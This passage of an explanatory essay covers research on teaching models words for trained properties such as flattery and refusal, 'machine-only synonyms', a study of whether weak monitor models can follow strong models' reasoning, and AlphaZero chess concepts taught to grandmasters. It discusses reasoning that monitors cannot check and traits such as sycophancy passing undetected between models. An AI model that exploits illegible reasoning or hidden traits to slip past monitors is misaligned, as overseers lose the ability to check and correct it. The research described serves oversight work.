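| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
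| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions worked about as well as the word itself for most properties. The exception was the habit of using "like", which the word conveyed almost perfectly and the description mostly failed to convey. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even the description's 32% came from Gemini noticing how often Gemma wrote "like" in the questionnaire, since Gemma may not have described the habit.

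A high score shows that a description causes the property, but not that it describes the property accurately. The description for incorrect answers included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. The model's answers were judged even more incorrect than the training examples, which is why the score was 127%, but they may have been incorrect in a different way.

### Machine-only synonyms

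Among the synonyms Gemma gave for the word trained on one-sentence answers was "lack". The researchers took this for a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer". Its answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2, so "lack" closed

$$\frac{15.8 - 42.9}{1.2 - 42.9} \approx 65\%$$

of the gap. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than a list of ingredients and the instruction to repeat. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, asking for a single-sentence answer in plain English does not produce the same terse tone.

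Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms, because their effect on a model does not follow from their ordinary meaning. "Lack" also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. This suggests that two models can share a meaning that people do not. But it concerns one word from an informal experiment, and Google made both models, so they may have learned the association from similar data.

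Some of Gemma's other synonyms probably reflect the word the embedding started from as much as what it came to mean in training. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". "Lack" has no such connection to its starting word. An odd request also doesn't always shorten the answers, since "record" closed none of the gap.

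Machine-only synonyms are a problem for feature labels because whether a label is wrong can depend on who reads it. If a model labelled a feature for terse answers "lack", a judge comparing the label with examples would probably reject it, and a person searching for brevity would never find it. The same label would still make a model answer tersely if put into a prompt.

One of the trained properties has no ordinary name. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a word for answers that Gemini scores as more probable than its usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. So a model can learn and use a concept that its users would struggle to describe.

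### Reasoning that a weaker model cannot use

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and safety researchers want other models to monitor those steps. This works only if the steps are legible, meaning the monitor can follow them. Earlier studies mostly had a strong model judge legibility, for instance by looking for meaningless text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that a strong model's judgments are little evidence of what a weak model can use.

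The study used 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B, received the opening part of each text and had to finish the problem. The score is the small models' accuracy $\mu(x)$ after seeing $x$ percent of the text, averaged over the whole range of $x$. If a small model succeeds once it has seen 30% of a text, the score is about 0.7, and if it needs 90%, the score is about 0.1.

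More accurate reasoning models tended to score slightly lower on this measure (correlation −0.39), and the length of their texts did not explain the difference. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so strong reasoning can be easy to follow. Twelve models are too few to establish a general trend.

A text can score low and still be ordinary English. GPT-OSS-120B's texts were concise and had little repetition, so they may just leave out steps that a strong model does not need to write down. A monitor could understand every sentence and still be unable to tell whether the argument is sound. The test does not cover closed models, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

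### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In all these cases, the missing property either had a familiar name or was one the researchers had defined. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned entirely by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that its network represents many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for concepts that nobody had defined.

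They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so each position comes with a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the network's activations $t$ moves into a preferred and an inferior line. The researchers looked for the sparsest direction $v$ that scores the preferred line at least as high throughout:

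$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

A vector of zeros would satisfy this inequality as written, so a working version needs a margin between the two sides. The resulting direction represents whatever the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of a player's pieces. A second version reverses the inequality for plans that prevent something.

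Many of these directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions. The researchers trained this early version on other positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it improved more than it did when trained on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

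The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept from $k$ human directions $u_i^h$ or $k$ AlphaZero directions $u_i^a$:

$$\text{novelty}_k = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

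They kept a concept only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score compares games, so a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could still score as novel. Both sets of directions also come from AlphaZero's own network, which may represent human ideas differently from how people do.

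### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The four world-champion grandmasters each solved four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept. They thought any label would oversimplify, so they offered only rough ones, such as piece maneuvers that span the whole board.

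| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the players found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. One concept involved provoking a small weakness near the enemy king that later made a queen sacrifice possible. The player who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, and called one of its plans useful but "not natural".

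The study by Schut and colleagues is the best available evidence that someone can learn a concept they had no word for, but it used very few puzzles. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, and the gain might still be statistically significant, but much less clearly.

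The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games between the two tests. World champions are hard to recruit, but a second group would have shown whether the players had only learned to expect strange moves in general. The researchers raise this possibility but consider it less likely for players of this standard, who look for surprising ideas all the time.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) add that in the final test players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which was scored as wrong. The players could apparently recognize an idea before they trusted it enough to play it.

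In the first filter, one network taught another. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the early version of AlphaZero reached a level on the concept that would otherwise have taken it between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. Examples alone can therefore extend a reader model's concepts, at least if its weights can change and it shares its teacher's design and early training. The experiment is weaker evidence about a reader model from another company.

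### Which misses get recorded

Researchers discovered each of these misses through an easily measured change, not by reading. A student model's favorite animal changed, an answer became shorter, or a chess program found a better move. A subtle change in how a model weighs its user's interests against its developer's might never produce such a clear signal, and it would then be missing from the research record as well as from the reader's description.

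The researchers also knew roughly where to look. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to carry a trait. They cite two studies from 2026 that have begun to find similar effects outside such datasets, one on sycophancy and the other on how models identify themselves. Schut and colleagues considered only concepts that a linear direction can represent, then discarded those that an earlier network could not learn. The grandmasters' progress therefore gives no evidence of how teachable the discarded concepts were.

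We cannot tell from these cases how common misses are, because we don't know what share of them researchers catch. Three documented kinds suggest about six in total if researchers catch half of all misses, and about 3,000 if they catch one in a thousand. Publication may also make misses look more common than they are, since a surprising failure makes a better paper than a dataset in which an ordinary reader found everything of interest.

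One team could estimate the rate by planting traits in some models and leaving others alone, then having a second team describe all the models without knowing which were which. The result would apply only to traits the first team could think of.
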